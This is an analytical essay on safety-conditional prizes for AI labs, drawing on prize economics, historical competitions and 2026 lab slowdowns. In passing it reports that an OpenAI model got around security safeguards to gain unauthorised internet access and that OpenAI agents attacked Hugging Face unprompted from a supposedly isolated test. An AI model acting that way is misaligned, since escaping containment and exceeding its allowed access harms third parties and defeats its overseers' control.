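# Prizes for Safe Transformative AI: How Rewards Could Change the Race Between AI Labs

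## Inducement prizes and the race between AI labs

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way of finding longitude at sea, and governments, newspapers and foundations have since offered them for long flights, preserved food and mathematical proofs. The Nobel Prize, by contrast, is a recognition prize, which honours work already done. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a small dataset, covers only prizes announced before anyone had reached the goal.

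To apply this idea to AI, a government could promise a large sum to the first company that builds transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This would be a safety-conditional prize, paid only if the company has shown that specified safeguards are in place. The company might show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

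The obvious worry is that prizes get people to hurry, and the AI labs are hurrying already.

### Five ways to pay for an invention

Suppose a health ministry wants a cheap kit that detects arsenic in well water, and will pay $10 million however it tries to get one.

| Instrument | How the $10 million moves | If no kit ever works |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The ministry gives a university lab $10 million at the start. | The money is gone. |
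| Procurement contract | The ministry picks one firm, agrees a specification and a date, and pays the firm $10 million for the job. | It depends on the terms: the ministry bears the loss if it agreed to cover costs, the firm if it agreed to a fixed price on delivery. |
| Patent | The ministry pays nothing. The inventor makes kits for $5 each and sells a million of them at $15, so buyers hand over $10 million above cost. | The inventor loses what it spent. |
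| Inducement prize | The ministry pays $10 million to the first team whose kit passes a published test. | The ministry keeps its money and every team bears its own costs. |
| Advance market commitment | Buyers pay $5 a kit and the ministry adds $10, for the first million kits that pass the test and find a buyer. | The ministry keeps its money and the developers bear their own costs. |

Economists call grants push funding because they pay for work before it is done, whereas pull funding pays for results. Williams's review of the economic literature, *Innovation inducement prizes*, classes both prizes and patents as pull funding. Procurement can be either push or pull. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Jason Crusan, drawing on his experience at NASA, said that fixed-price contracts work best when an agency can name specific deliverables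 and a timeline.

Prizes differ most from up-front funding when a project fails. NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build the X-33, a demonstrator for a reusable launch vehicle, and cancelled the programme after trouble with the fuel tanks. Kalil (2006) points out in *Prizes for Technological Innovation* that nobody expected the company to give the money back. A prize moves that risk onto the entrants, who then have to find the money to compete. It can also make them secretive. Williams cites several authors who think that grant holders share and publish more than teams chasing a prize. Secrecy would be a drawback in AI safety, where a method for controlling a model does the most good if every lab has it.

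Under a patent, the kit sells for $15 although it costs only $5 to make, so a household that would have paid $8 goes without. An advance market commitment (a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets set standards, made before the product exists) lowers the price enough for that household to get its kit. Governments and the Gates Foundation tried this in 2009 with $1.5 billion for a pneumococcal vaccine. The commitment also pays out only as people use the product. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have mostly gone to demonstration projects rather than to things that work at scale, and they suggest tying the reward to a market test. AI prizes would face a similar problem, since a lab might demonstrate its safeguards convincingly on the day of judging, but that would be weak evidence of how they would perform over two years of use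 by millions of people.

The prizes under discussion in American policy are mostly what Williams calls voluntary, meaning the winner can still rely on patents and sales. An AI lab that won a government prize would presumably keep its customers, so the prize would add to whatever it earned from the market.

### When prizes work

The textbook case for a prize has three conditions, and none of them is exotic.

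A prize makes sense when the sponsor can't predict who will win. If it knows who will solve the problem, it can simply hire them. Charles Lindbergh won the prize for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris by flying alone in a single-engine plane. Conventional wisdom called for several engines and a large crew, so a sensible grant committee would have backed someone else. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, argues more generally that specifying the goal but leaving the method open lowers the barriers to entry and attracts people the sponsor would not have thought of.

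The sponsor also has to be able to specify the goal, which can be difficult. The physicist Richard Feynman once offered $1,000 for a minuscule electric motor, hoping to start a new science of the very small, but an engineer won the money using conventional tools. Vague goals cause other problems. Kalil warns that ambiguity about how someone can win deters entrants and can lead to litigation.

Success should also be easy to verify. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good target because mathematicians can check it and, once they have, there is little left to dispute. Consumer products are worse targets. In one American competition for an efficient refrigerator, the model that won on technical specifications sold badly, and only a sales requirement stopped the sponsors from paying out most of the money.

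The simplest way to pick a winner is to pay whoever finishes first, but in Kalil's words this "may reward speed over quality". Judges can weigh other factors, though this makes their decisions more subjective. How to pick the winner is the main difficulty in designing a prize for advanced AI, even though it is a minor detail for most prizes.

All this rests more on economic theory and familiar examples than on measurement. Measuring a prize's effect requires estimating what inventors would have done without it. Williams looked for studies that had done this and found very few.

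AI labs don't fit the first condition very well. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a prize for building one will not discover an unknown outsider like Lindbergh. Kalil says a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics would fail if the physicists first had to raise billions for a new accelerator, but in AI, investors have already provided the billions.

The usual argument for public money also fits capable AI models poorly. It holds that the government should add to what the market pays inventors because they keep too little of the value they create. Kalil cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators captured 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But it is hard to believe that the market encourages capable AI models so little that public money is needed, and a prize for capability alone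 would add that money to a race that is already privately funded. Safeguards look like a better candidate, because much of the benefit of a careful lab goes to people who never buy anything from it.

### The race in late 2026

The labs are competing for a commercial prize, meaning the profit and market position that a leading lab expects to win without any public reward. This prize is large enough that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

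Race dynamics are the way each lab's speed and caution depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose one lab is a month ahead of another. If the leader spends two extra months testing its safeguards and the follower does not, the leader comes second and may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that tested less. Both labs can foresee this. Each might gladly test for longer if it knew the other would, but cut its testing short because it doesn't know.

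The loss may also compound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting good at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a lab that finishes a model late also starts late on everything that model would have helped it build.

Amodei's essay called for slowing down, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs with the same access as employees, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Employees of AI companies have also asked governments to pace frontier development, in an open letter called "Pacing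 the Frontier". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims and were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They still wanted some preparation, and one of their tests for any measure is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious labs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some of their work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also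 try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. On the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI wants proof of adequate safeguards before AI crosses each new capability threshold. This is quite close to the condition in a safety-conditional prize, but without the prize money.

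These steps are modest. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on the November essay, says Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before a far more capable model may help build its successors.

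Both companies say that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI said publicly that this had happened to it in September. Both also gain from looking responsible, so their claims deserve some skepticism. Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the question. It rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the outlet's article, mentions that a broker issued a favourable first rating and that the company joined an MSCI index on the same day. The same article reports that Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor thinks a slowdown would suit the labs, since each better model costs far more than the last and investors would like to see a profit. This seems right as a reason for all the labs to slow down together, but it gives no single lab a reason to go first.

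A simple agreement among competitors to slow down is legally awkward because it may look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers his own answer to the race, arguing that competition can spread good practice as well as bad, which he calls a race to the top. He says Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to that concession by arguing that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals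 into both races. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for that to be a good trade.

Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example for other labs. He wants binding rules because, he argues, one company that ignores them could endanger everybody. A prize would instead change what a lab stands to gain by being careful, without forbidding anything or requiring competitors to agree.

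### What a prize could pay for

People who talk about "a prize for safe AI" can mean quite different things by it.

A prize for safe AI may mean a prize for safety tools that anyone may build. A sponsor could ask for a device that lets an inspector confirm what a data centre is running. Fist and colleagues want the American government to speed up this kind of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can still make agreements. Such tools best fit the textbook conditions for a prize, because an outsider might win, an engineer can write down what the device must do, and a laboratory can test it. The prize also doesn't reward anyone for building a more capable model. But an AI lab in a hurry can leave an excellent tool unused.

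A prize could also reward safe conduct during development. Any lab that let evaluators in, or kept to a waiting period, would receive money. A lab that built a less powerful system with better safeguards might also receive a second prize, which rewards a result short of the most powerful system or a lab that does not come first. Second prizes make losing less painful, so labs have less reason to cut their testing short. Conduct is easier to check than safety, because an inspector can establish whether a lab waited 14 days without knowing whether its model is dangerous. But a lab could follow every rule and still build a dangerous model.

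The most ambitious version pays the first lab to build a safe advanced system, and it is the furthest from the textbook case for an inducement prize. The sponsor would have to define "safe" for a system that nobody has built, then judge the entry while a rival was perhaps weeks behind. The prize would also reward something very similar to what Amodei insists the race to the top does not mean, "rushing to build safe AI faster than ...". Its supporters can answer that the labs are already rushing for commercial rewards, which come with no safety condition of this kind.

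## Proposals to reward the first lab that builds advanced AI with safeguards

No government, legislator or think tank seems to have proposed a prize for the first lab to build transformative AI with demonstrated safeguards. Several schemes reward either safety work, with no prize for being first, or a technical capability, with no requirement that it be safe.

### A prize that the labs would pay

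The closest thing to a worked-out design comes from an amateur, who had posted it on an online forum by early 2024 and thought of sending it to XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large prize competitions. Its stated aim is a safe, aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual work about as well as people can. An aligned system reliably does what people intend. The system would have to run for at least three months without apparent misalignment, which the author treats as an indication of safety, not proof.

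Under one proposal, AI companies would pay the prize rather than receive it. For example, if a graduate student worked out how to stop a model from deceiving its operators and a lab built the method into its AGI, the lab would owe the student a prize after three months without visible trouble. No one would owe anything if no lab ever used the method.

The prize fund would be at least $10 million, with $5 million or more available to a single winner. Five companies might contribute $2 million each. Entrants would have four years to apply. A technique used only in a near-AGI product would earn less, though it could earn more later if it also worked in an AGI. Entries would have to be concrete enough for a skilled engineer to build, and nobody could win with an idea that was already public or that a sponsoring company had developed in private. Three independent judges would make the final decision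 on who wins and how much they receive.

The judges would find it harder to establish the facts, because outsiders can't see which techniques went into a closed model and the scheme relies on the company to disclose them. The author expects companies to be honest because the sums are small next to the profits from AGI and a scandal would be embarrassing. That may be right, but if the sums are too small to be worth lying about, they are also too small to change how a lab behaves. The total prize money is about one eight-thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. If anything, the scheme would slightly discourage labs from adopting outsiders' safeguards, since they pay only if they adopt one.

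Techniques that improve both safety and performance pose another problem. The companies, in consultation with the judges, could withhold the prize for such a technique if they thought it was too risky to admit using it. A lot of good safety work might improve both, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. And the three months begin only once the technique is in a product, so the company's customers would be taking part in the test.

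### GoodAI's two rounds

The Czech AI company GoodAI ran the General AI Challenge, a competition with several rounds that was open to anyone, as Quartz described in *There's $5 million in prize money to build Facebook's vision*.

The first round rewarded capability. *General AI Challenge* (2017), the paper that introduced it, set the goal of "gradual learning", which means reusing what one has already learned to learn new things faster. Entrants built a program that exchanged bytes with a simulated environment and received feedback on its answers. GoodAI's *Round results* records that the jury chose no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists: a former astronaut, a theoretical physicist, a Japanese computer scientist and a Microsoft engineer who pursued general AI as a hobby. So the prize attracted outsiders, as the theory of inducement prizes predicts, but none solved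 the problem.

The second round, in 2018, was about the AI race. GoodAI asked for ways to deal with the dangers that developers might neglect safety in order to use the technology sooner and that only a few people might share in the benefits. According to GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists*, 194 people or teams registered and 59 entries came in. Five judges scored the shortlisted entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. "Acceptance" meant the chance that the companies and governments involved would go along with the idea.

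Three entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up won $2,000 each. They included a plan for self-regulation, a proposal for a guild of AI engineers and a theory of how countries might coordinate. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, called this a first stage meant to collect ideas as diverse as possible. Rosa, who runs GoodAI and was one of the judges, planned to move on to measurable targets and tests of how robust the solutions were.

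The two rounds paid out a total of $22,000, from a challenge that advertised $5 million in prize money. They also show that it is much easier to award a prize for ideas about safety than for a working system. The first jury could withhold its top prize because a program either learns efficiently or it doesn't, whereas a panel scoring essays will always find one that is better than the rest. Neither round shows how a large reward would affect an AI lab, because no leading lab had anything at stake.

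### What Congress has considered

American politicians like AI prizes, but mostly for using AI and not for making it safe. The main example is the AI Grand Challenges Act, which would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) run competitions in fields such as health, energy and cybersecurity. FedScoop's *NSF would award millions in AI prizes under bipartisan Senate bill* covered the original version from 2024. Each prize would be worth at least $1 million, and $10 million would go to the winner of a cancer challenge whose goal was to increase the quality-adjusted life years of people with cancer or likely to get it. (A quality-adjusted life year counts a year of life for less if the person spends it in poor health.)

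That bill failed to advance in either chamber. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reports that its supporters reintroduced it in February 2026 with the same minimum amounts. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the new Senate version since its introduction. The new House version was still in committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup (2026).

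The new bill has features that a prize for safe AI could borrow. The NSF could accept money from companies, charities, states and other agencies, but *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026) specifies that the NSF could not consider this support when choosing winners. That rule would matter a good deal if AI labs both donated and competed. BillTrack50 (2026) adds that winners would have to be American and that a prize could exceed $50 million under certain conditions.

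Safety is a small part of the bill, which allows challenges on problems with AI systems themselves, such as bias and explainability. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, said that by leading in AI "we can ensure strong safeguards are built in". The same hope is behind a first-lab prize, but leading in AI does not by itself produce safeguards.

The prize bill doesn't test the labs' safeguards, but another of its sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, has been working on separate safety legislation. He and Representative Lori Trahan drafted a large AI package whose safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't offer a prize. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would make developers of the most capable models publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.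 In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

Agencies can also run prizes without a new law of this kind. TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition* describes $7.95 million in prizes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for automated reviews of medical evidence and for research apps. Although the agency calls this its "Super Intelligence" initiative, entrants don't have to build a superintelligence to win. The agency uses the term only because a presidential order of September 29 directed departments to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

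Computer scientists outside government have made similar choices. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) proposed 18 milestones and a set of prizes to steer AI towards the public good, but deliberately left AGI aside to concentrate on current and near-term systems.

Two proposals would redirect the leading labs' work without giving anyone a reason to reach a more powerful system first. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A 2026 Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, calls for each lab to commit at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public.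 The outside evaluators whom the labs have agreed to admit would check that it did.

### The quantum competition as a template

The best existing template for a large government technology prize is the US Department of Energy's Quantum Genesis Q Competition, which opened in September 2026 with up to $215 million in planned funding. Companies have to build a quantum computer that can do useful science.

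The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, and qubits make errors constantly. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit and correct the errors as they occur. A machine that keeps calculating correctly in this way is called fault-tolerant. The number of logical qubits is therefore a rough measure of how large a problem the machine can handle, and the department has tied most of its money to that number.

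The amounts below come from MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems*. The last column is a guess at how a sponsor might adapt each part for AI.

| Part | Money | What earns it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Up to $1.5 million per company | Early milestones | A credible plan for building and testing safeguards |
| Phase II, general pool | $100 million, shared | At least 100 logical qubits | A stated capability, with safeguards that pass a set test |
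| Phase II, first bonus pool | $50 million | At least 150 logical qubits | The same capability, with safeguards that pass a harder test |
| Phase II, second bonus pool | $50 million | At least 200 logical qubits | The same capability, with safeguards that pass a harder test still |
| Separate testbed | $45 million, for national laboratories | Methods for checking the machines | Independent evaluators, hired before any lab enters |

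The bonus pools need to change the most. The department pays more for a more powerful machine, which is fine for quantum computers. An AI sponsor that copied this rule would pay extra for more powerful AI, which is what it was worried about. It would do better to set a fixed capability requirement and pay more for better safeguards.

The way the department shares the money is more promising. Suppose three companies reach 100 logical qubits, two of them reach 150 and one reaches 200. If the department divides each pool equally, the best company gets about $108 million, the next $58 million and the last $33 million. Coming second is disappointing but not ruinous, so a company that has fallen behind still has a reason to do the job properly. Competition is less intense between companies than between countries. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* reports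 that Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, wants the United States to be "the first nation to demonstrate this capability".

The department is also funding tests before it has anything to test. The national laboratories will develop them for every layer of the machines, from individual components to algorithms, and they should work for any type of hardware. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Launches $215M Quantum Genesis Q Competition* puts first-year funding at $14 million for the tests and $2.5 million for the competition itself. The rest of the money for both programmes depends on Congress. Spending more on testing than on the competitors at the start seems right, and it would be even more important for AI, where the tests are worse.

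The threshold changed even though the target was countable. In June, Quantum Computing Report described a competition for machines with 150 to 250 logical qubits by 2028. By September, a company could qualify for the general pool with 100. The change was not improper, since no one had applied yet, and larger machines still earn a bonus. But the sponsor of an AI prize would face pressure to lower a safety threshold in the same way, perhaps while negotiating with an impatient lab.

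The department also requires entrants to show hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations and run scientific demonstration programs, to try to stop companies from winning with a machine that has impressive numbers but isn't useful. The sponsor of a prize for safe AI would have to check that the safeguards still worked when the model was being useful, because the easiest model to make safe is one that refuses nearly every request.

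The competition sets no safety condition, which is reasonable because a quantum computer with 200 logical qubits poses no obvious danger. The template therefore shows how to stage and share payments and fund independent checks, but not how to decide whether a powerful system is safe enough to reward.

### The case for a first-lab prize

Advocates of AI safety prizes mostly want to pay for research and tools. Much of their reasoning would also apply to a prize for a lab, though some of it would be weaker in that case.

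These proposals start with two advantages of any inducement prize. The funder pays only for success and doesn't have to pick the winner in advance. Delaney adds in *AI safety prizes* that applicants know things about their own chances that they can't easily prove to a funder. A government might be quite bad at telling which lab has the best safety team, but with a prize it could wait to see which lab succeeds.

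Prizes usually spare the sponsor from having to pick a winner in advance, but this matters less when so few labs could win. They also let the sponsor pay only for success, which is less reassuring here than usual. If the first lab to build transformative AI gets the safeguards badly wrong, the harm would matter more than the prize money saved.

Advocates also think that a big enough prize would attract people and capital that grants never reach. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay about what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its funds, imagines billions of dollars in prizes. Investors would back promising contestants in return for a share of the winnings, and the prestige of a major prize would help attract talented managers. The essay concedes that these people would care about meeting the sponsor's specification, not about safety itself, so the specification would have to be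 very good. It cites an XPRIZE contest whose organisers changed the rules midway and then withheld the grand prize from teams that had met the objective criteria but failed a subjective judgement.

For a lab, the promise of outside capital adds little, because investors are already paying for the hope of safe and powerful AI. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes a safe superintelligence as its one goal and its one product. It has raised a reported $8 billion, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

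A prize could attach a monetary value to safeguards. At present, a safety team that asks its chief executive for three more months of testing is asking the company to give up three months of sales. If a large prize depended on passing the tests, the team could set the prize money against those lost sales, and the finance department might even support the delay. Winning would also show publicly that the lab was careful, which could help it with customers, regulators and recruits. This is the strongest part of the case for a prize, and it depends on outside judges whom a lab can't fool.

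### A reason to hurry

The main objection to a prize for the first lab is that it would make winning more valuable, giving labs another reason to hurry in a race that is already too fast. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs have signed the letter calling for a slower pace, according to Townhall. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to prioritise safety.

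The safety condition denies the prize to a lab that cuts corners on safeguards, but it protects only the part of the work that the judges examine. Suppose a lab needs ten months to build a system and four months to test its safeguards, and it expects a rival to finish at about the same time. If the judges are lax, the lab can save a month on testing, and if they are strict, it can still test for the full four months but try to build the system in nine. The rival will reason the same way, so the prize could bring the dangerous capability forward even if the judging is perfect.

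The recent training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the labs have some choice about their speed, and a prize for finishing first would give them more reason to avoid such delays. A supporter could also argue that the labs are already going as fast as they can, so a prize would change how they test and not how fast they build. This argument might have been convincing a year ago, before the delays.

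Once one lab has won, the prize no longer gives the others a reason to pass the tests, and they may be only weeks from finishing systems of their own. Sharing the money, as the Energy Department plans to do, would keep some of them interested in passing. A second prize, which the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have suggested for AI races, might do the same.

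## What past prizes did to effort, speed and safety

Sponsors have offered prizes for centuries, and there is decent evidence that prizes raise effort. Most of it comes from fields such as farm machinery, where an inventor who hurried risked little more than embarrassment. The evidence about danger is a handful of stories, and the best of them are about pilots who tried to cross oceans in 1926 and 1927.

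### A small count of prizes

AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours looking for prizes with a well-specified technical or intellectual goal. Its table has eight rows, including one for six XPRIZE contests and one for the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics. Another row covers the *Daily Mail*'s flying prizes but doesn't give each one's outcome. The other seven rows cover 18 prizes, and as of August 2022, seven of these had been won and eleven were still open.

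None of the 18 prizes in the table is listed as a failure. But a day or two of searching will mostly turn up famous prizes, and prizes tend to become famous when somebody wins them. The table doesn't record that the Google Lunar XPRIZE had expired without a winner in 2018. AI Impacts labels the whole project incomplete.

A winner doesn't prove that a prize had any effect. The table lists Grigori Perelman as the winner of a million-dollar Millennium Prize, but he turned the money down.

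### Ploughs, medals and patents

Testing whether prizes cause invention requires prizes whose timing doesn't depend on how promising a field already is. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses such prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which ran competitions for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries and the society made 1,986 awards.

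For much of that century the society aimed its prizes at whatever it thought most needed improving, so a burst of new reapers in a year of reaper prizes might mean only that reapers were a busy field. From 1856 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year rotation: tillage and drainage in one year, cultivating and harvesting crops in the next, and preparing crops for market and food for cattle in the third. Good ideas are unlikely to have arrived on the same schedule, so if patents for ploughs rose in plough years, the prizes were probably the reason.

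The economists found large effects on the number of entries and statistically significant effects on patents. Both effects were larger during the rotation. Entrants' patenting peaked in the year of the show, about a year after the society announced the prizes.

The 2011 paper also checked whether inventors had moved over from other kinds of machinery. It found that they were not significantly more likely to switch fields when a prize was on offer, and concluded that switching couldn't explain the boost. A later version under the same title, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), allows that switching explains part of it. That would disappoint most sponsors, but it might be good news for AI, because a safety prize would achieve its purpose if it moved researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

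The cash prizes were small, covering on average about a third of the price of one of the winner's machines. Medals had more effect than money, and the gold medal had the most, apparently because the society's approval was excellent advertising. An AI lab might likewise value a government's certificate more than its cash, if the certificate was hard to get.

The society's medals were hard to win. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms during the harvest, and in 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. An improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it a year later. The expense of such testing was a major reason the society later held fewer competitions.

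Established manufacturers disliked the prize system, and in 1855 some of them complained that it was "an undue stimulus to competition". Stimulating competition was largely the purpose of prizes for ploughs, but it is the main objection to prizes for AI.

Prizes can also draw attention to a field. After the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, American patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40 percent compared with the other exhibits. The judges honoured inventions that already existed, so this is evidence about the effect of publicity more than about whether offering a prize leads people to invent.

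*Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts, is less favourable to prizes. It matches several thousand of the society's inducement prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records and biographical information about the applicants. Inventors of commercially valuable things typically patented them and skipped the prize. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors often had to choose between a patent and a prize, whereas an AI lab probably could have both the prize and its commercial profits. Still, the finding suggests that prizes do little to attract people who expect to earn far more elsewhere.

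These studies count entries and patents. They can't show whether the inventors took more risks.

### Longitude and what counts as proof

In 1714, Britain's Parliament offered up to £20,000, or about $5.7 million in 2022 money, for a way to find longitude at sea. A navigator who knows the time at home can compare it with local time by the sun, and each hour of difference is 15 degrees of longitude. This method needed a clock that stayed accurate on a rolling ship, which was hard to build. John Harrison spent some 45 years on the problem, and the commissioners who ran the scheme began paying him in 1737, long before he finished.

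When John Harrison's watch did well on trial voyages in the 1760s, he and the commissioners disagreed about what it had proved. The law required a method that was practicable and useful at sea. Harrison thought a watch that had kept time across the Atlantic obviously qualified. The commissioners suspected that one good voyage might be luck, and a watch that only Harrison could make was of limited use to a navy. They wanted him to reveal the design and wanted to see other makers copy it, which he regarded as changing the terms after he had met them. Brunt and colleagues record that he had to wait until 1773, when he was 80, for partial payment.

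Sources still disagree on whether the prize was awarded. AI Impacts lists it as awarded and dates it from 1714 to 1735, while some economists count it as a prize that the government never paid.

The commissioners' question was a good one, but they asked it about fifty years too late. The sponsor of an AI prize would face the same question if a lab's safeguards passed a single round of tests. The sponsor would need to say in advance whether one pass was enough and whether the lab had to show that others could reproduce the result.

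Harrison did not rush his work. The longitude prize scheme had no fixed deadline and supported him along the way. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) uses data on inventors of marine chronometers, the clocks that ships came to use, to argue that the prize drew in key inventors, progress payments helped fund research, and patents led inventors to disclose their methods. An earlier version (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the payments did not systematically influence how many inventors entered or patented. Both could be true if the payments mostly helped inventors like Harrison continue their work and attracted few new ones.

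Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that people misunderstand the longitude rewards and that prizes are best at promoting refinements rather than revolutions. If so, a prize would be better suited to improving safeguards for familiar kinds of model than to developing safeguards for a system that nobody has built.

### A desert, the Moon and a vaccine

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. None finished, as the entrants crashed, broke down or caught fire. A day later DARPA announced a second contest with twice the prize money, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's vehicle won in under seven hours. The Stanford team's leader and an engineer from Carnegie Mellon's team later founded Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

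This prize went to the fastest vehicle, so it directly rewarded speed. But the vehicles were empty and the course was in a desert, so a team that took a foolish risk lost only a vehicle. If a race can be made harmless, it is by holding it where failures do little damage, as this sponsor did. An AI lab can do something similar by testing a model in isolation, though the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI had thought was isolated.

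The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered up to $30 million for landing a privately funded robot on the Moon. The teams spent more than $420 million in total, but none of them won. That result is attractive to a sponsor, because others put about $14 into the field for every dollar the sponsor offered. It would be much less attractive in AI, because an unclaimed prize for a safe advanced system could leave behind several advanced systems that had failed the safety test.

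The $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is the closest of these cases to a safety-conditional prize. The money was available only for vaccines that met safety and efficacy standards set in advance. The sponsors paid for each dose instead of writing, as The Living Library puts it, one giant cheque, so companies that qualified after the first could still earn money.

By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The price for poor countries fell to $2 to $3 a dose, compared with $50 to $100 in rich ones. It is harder to say how much of this the commitment caused, because the profitable market in rich countries already gave manufacturers a reason to develop the vaccines. The commitment's clearest contribution was getting the vaccines to children whose governments couldn't pay rich-country prices.

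A bad vaccine would have put children at risk rather than the companies, which makes this case more like AI than any of the flights below. The safety condition could work because medicine already had clinical trials and regulators who could interpret them, so the sponsors didn't have to invent a way to measure safety while companies were competing for the money.

### Six deaths on the way to Paris

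In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, the prize Lindbergh eventually won. Nobody tried for five years, because no aircraft could do it. When Orteig renewed the offer in 1925, the sum was the same, but the flight had come within reach and several teams thought they could win. An AI prize could likewise affect the labs' speed even if it seems small or speculative, since the labs believe they are close to transformative AI.

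Six men died before anyone won the prize. The French war ace René Fonck made the first attempt in September 1926. His $100,000 aircraft was badly overloaded and crashed in flames on take-off, killing two of his three companions. In April 1927 Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster died on a test flight about a week before they hoped to leave for Paris. Another favourite, the polar explorer Richard Byrd, crashed in a test the same month, and three men were hurt. On May 8 Charles Nungesser and François Coli took off from Paris and disappeared.

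Lindbergh left New York on May 20, while the weather was still clearing and his rivals were waiting, and flew for more than 33 hours without a radio, sextant or parachute. Some of this was reckless and some of it was good engineering. Leaving equipment behind let him carry more fuel and still take off, and two of Fonck's crew had just died because their plane was too heavy. Even with hindsight it is hard to tell which of his shortcuts were clever and which were lucky, and a judge who looked only at the result would have called them all clever.

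The Orteig Prize doesn't explain all the deaths. In the spring and summer of 1927, 40 pilots attempted long flights over oceans, and 21 people died. Some of those pilots were pursuing other prizes, records or fame. Even without the prize money, Lindbergh's flight would have made him the most famous man in America.

### The Dole Air Race

Four days after Lindbergh landed, the pineapple magnate James Dole offered $25,000 to the winner of an air race from the American mainland to Hawaii and $10,000 to the runner-up. According to HistoryNet, two Honolulu newspapermen gave him the idea and promised him plenty of press coverage. The race was set to start on August 12, which gave the contestants about eleven weeks to prepare.

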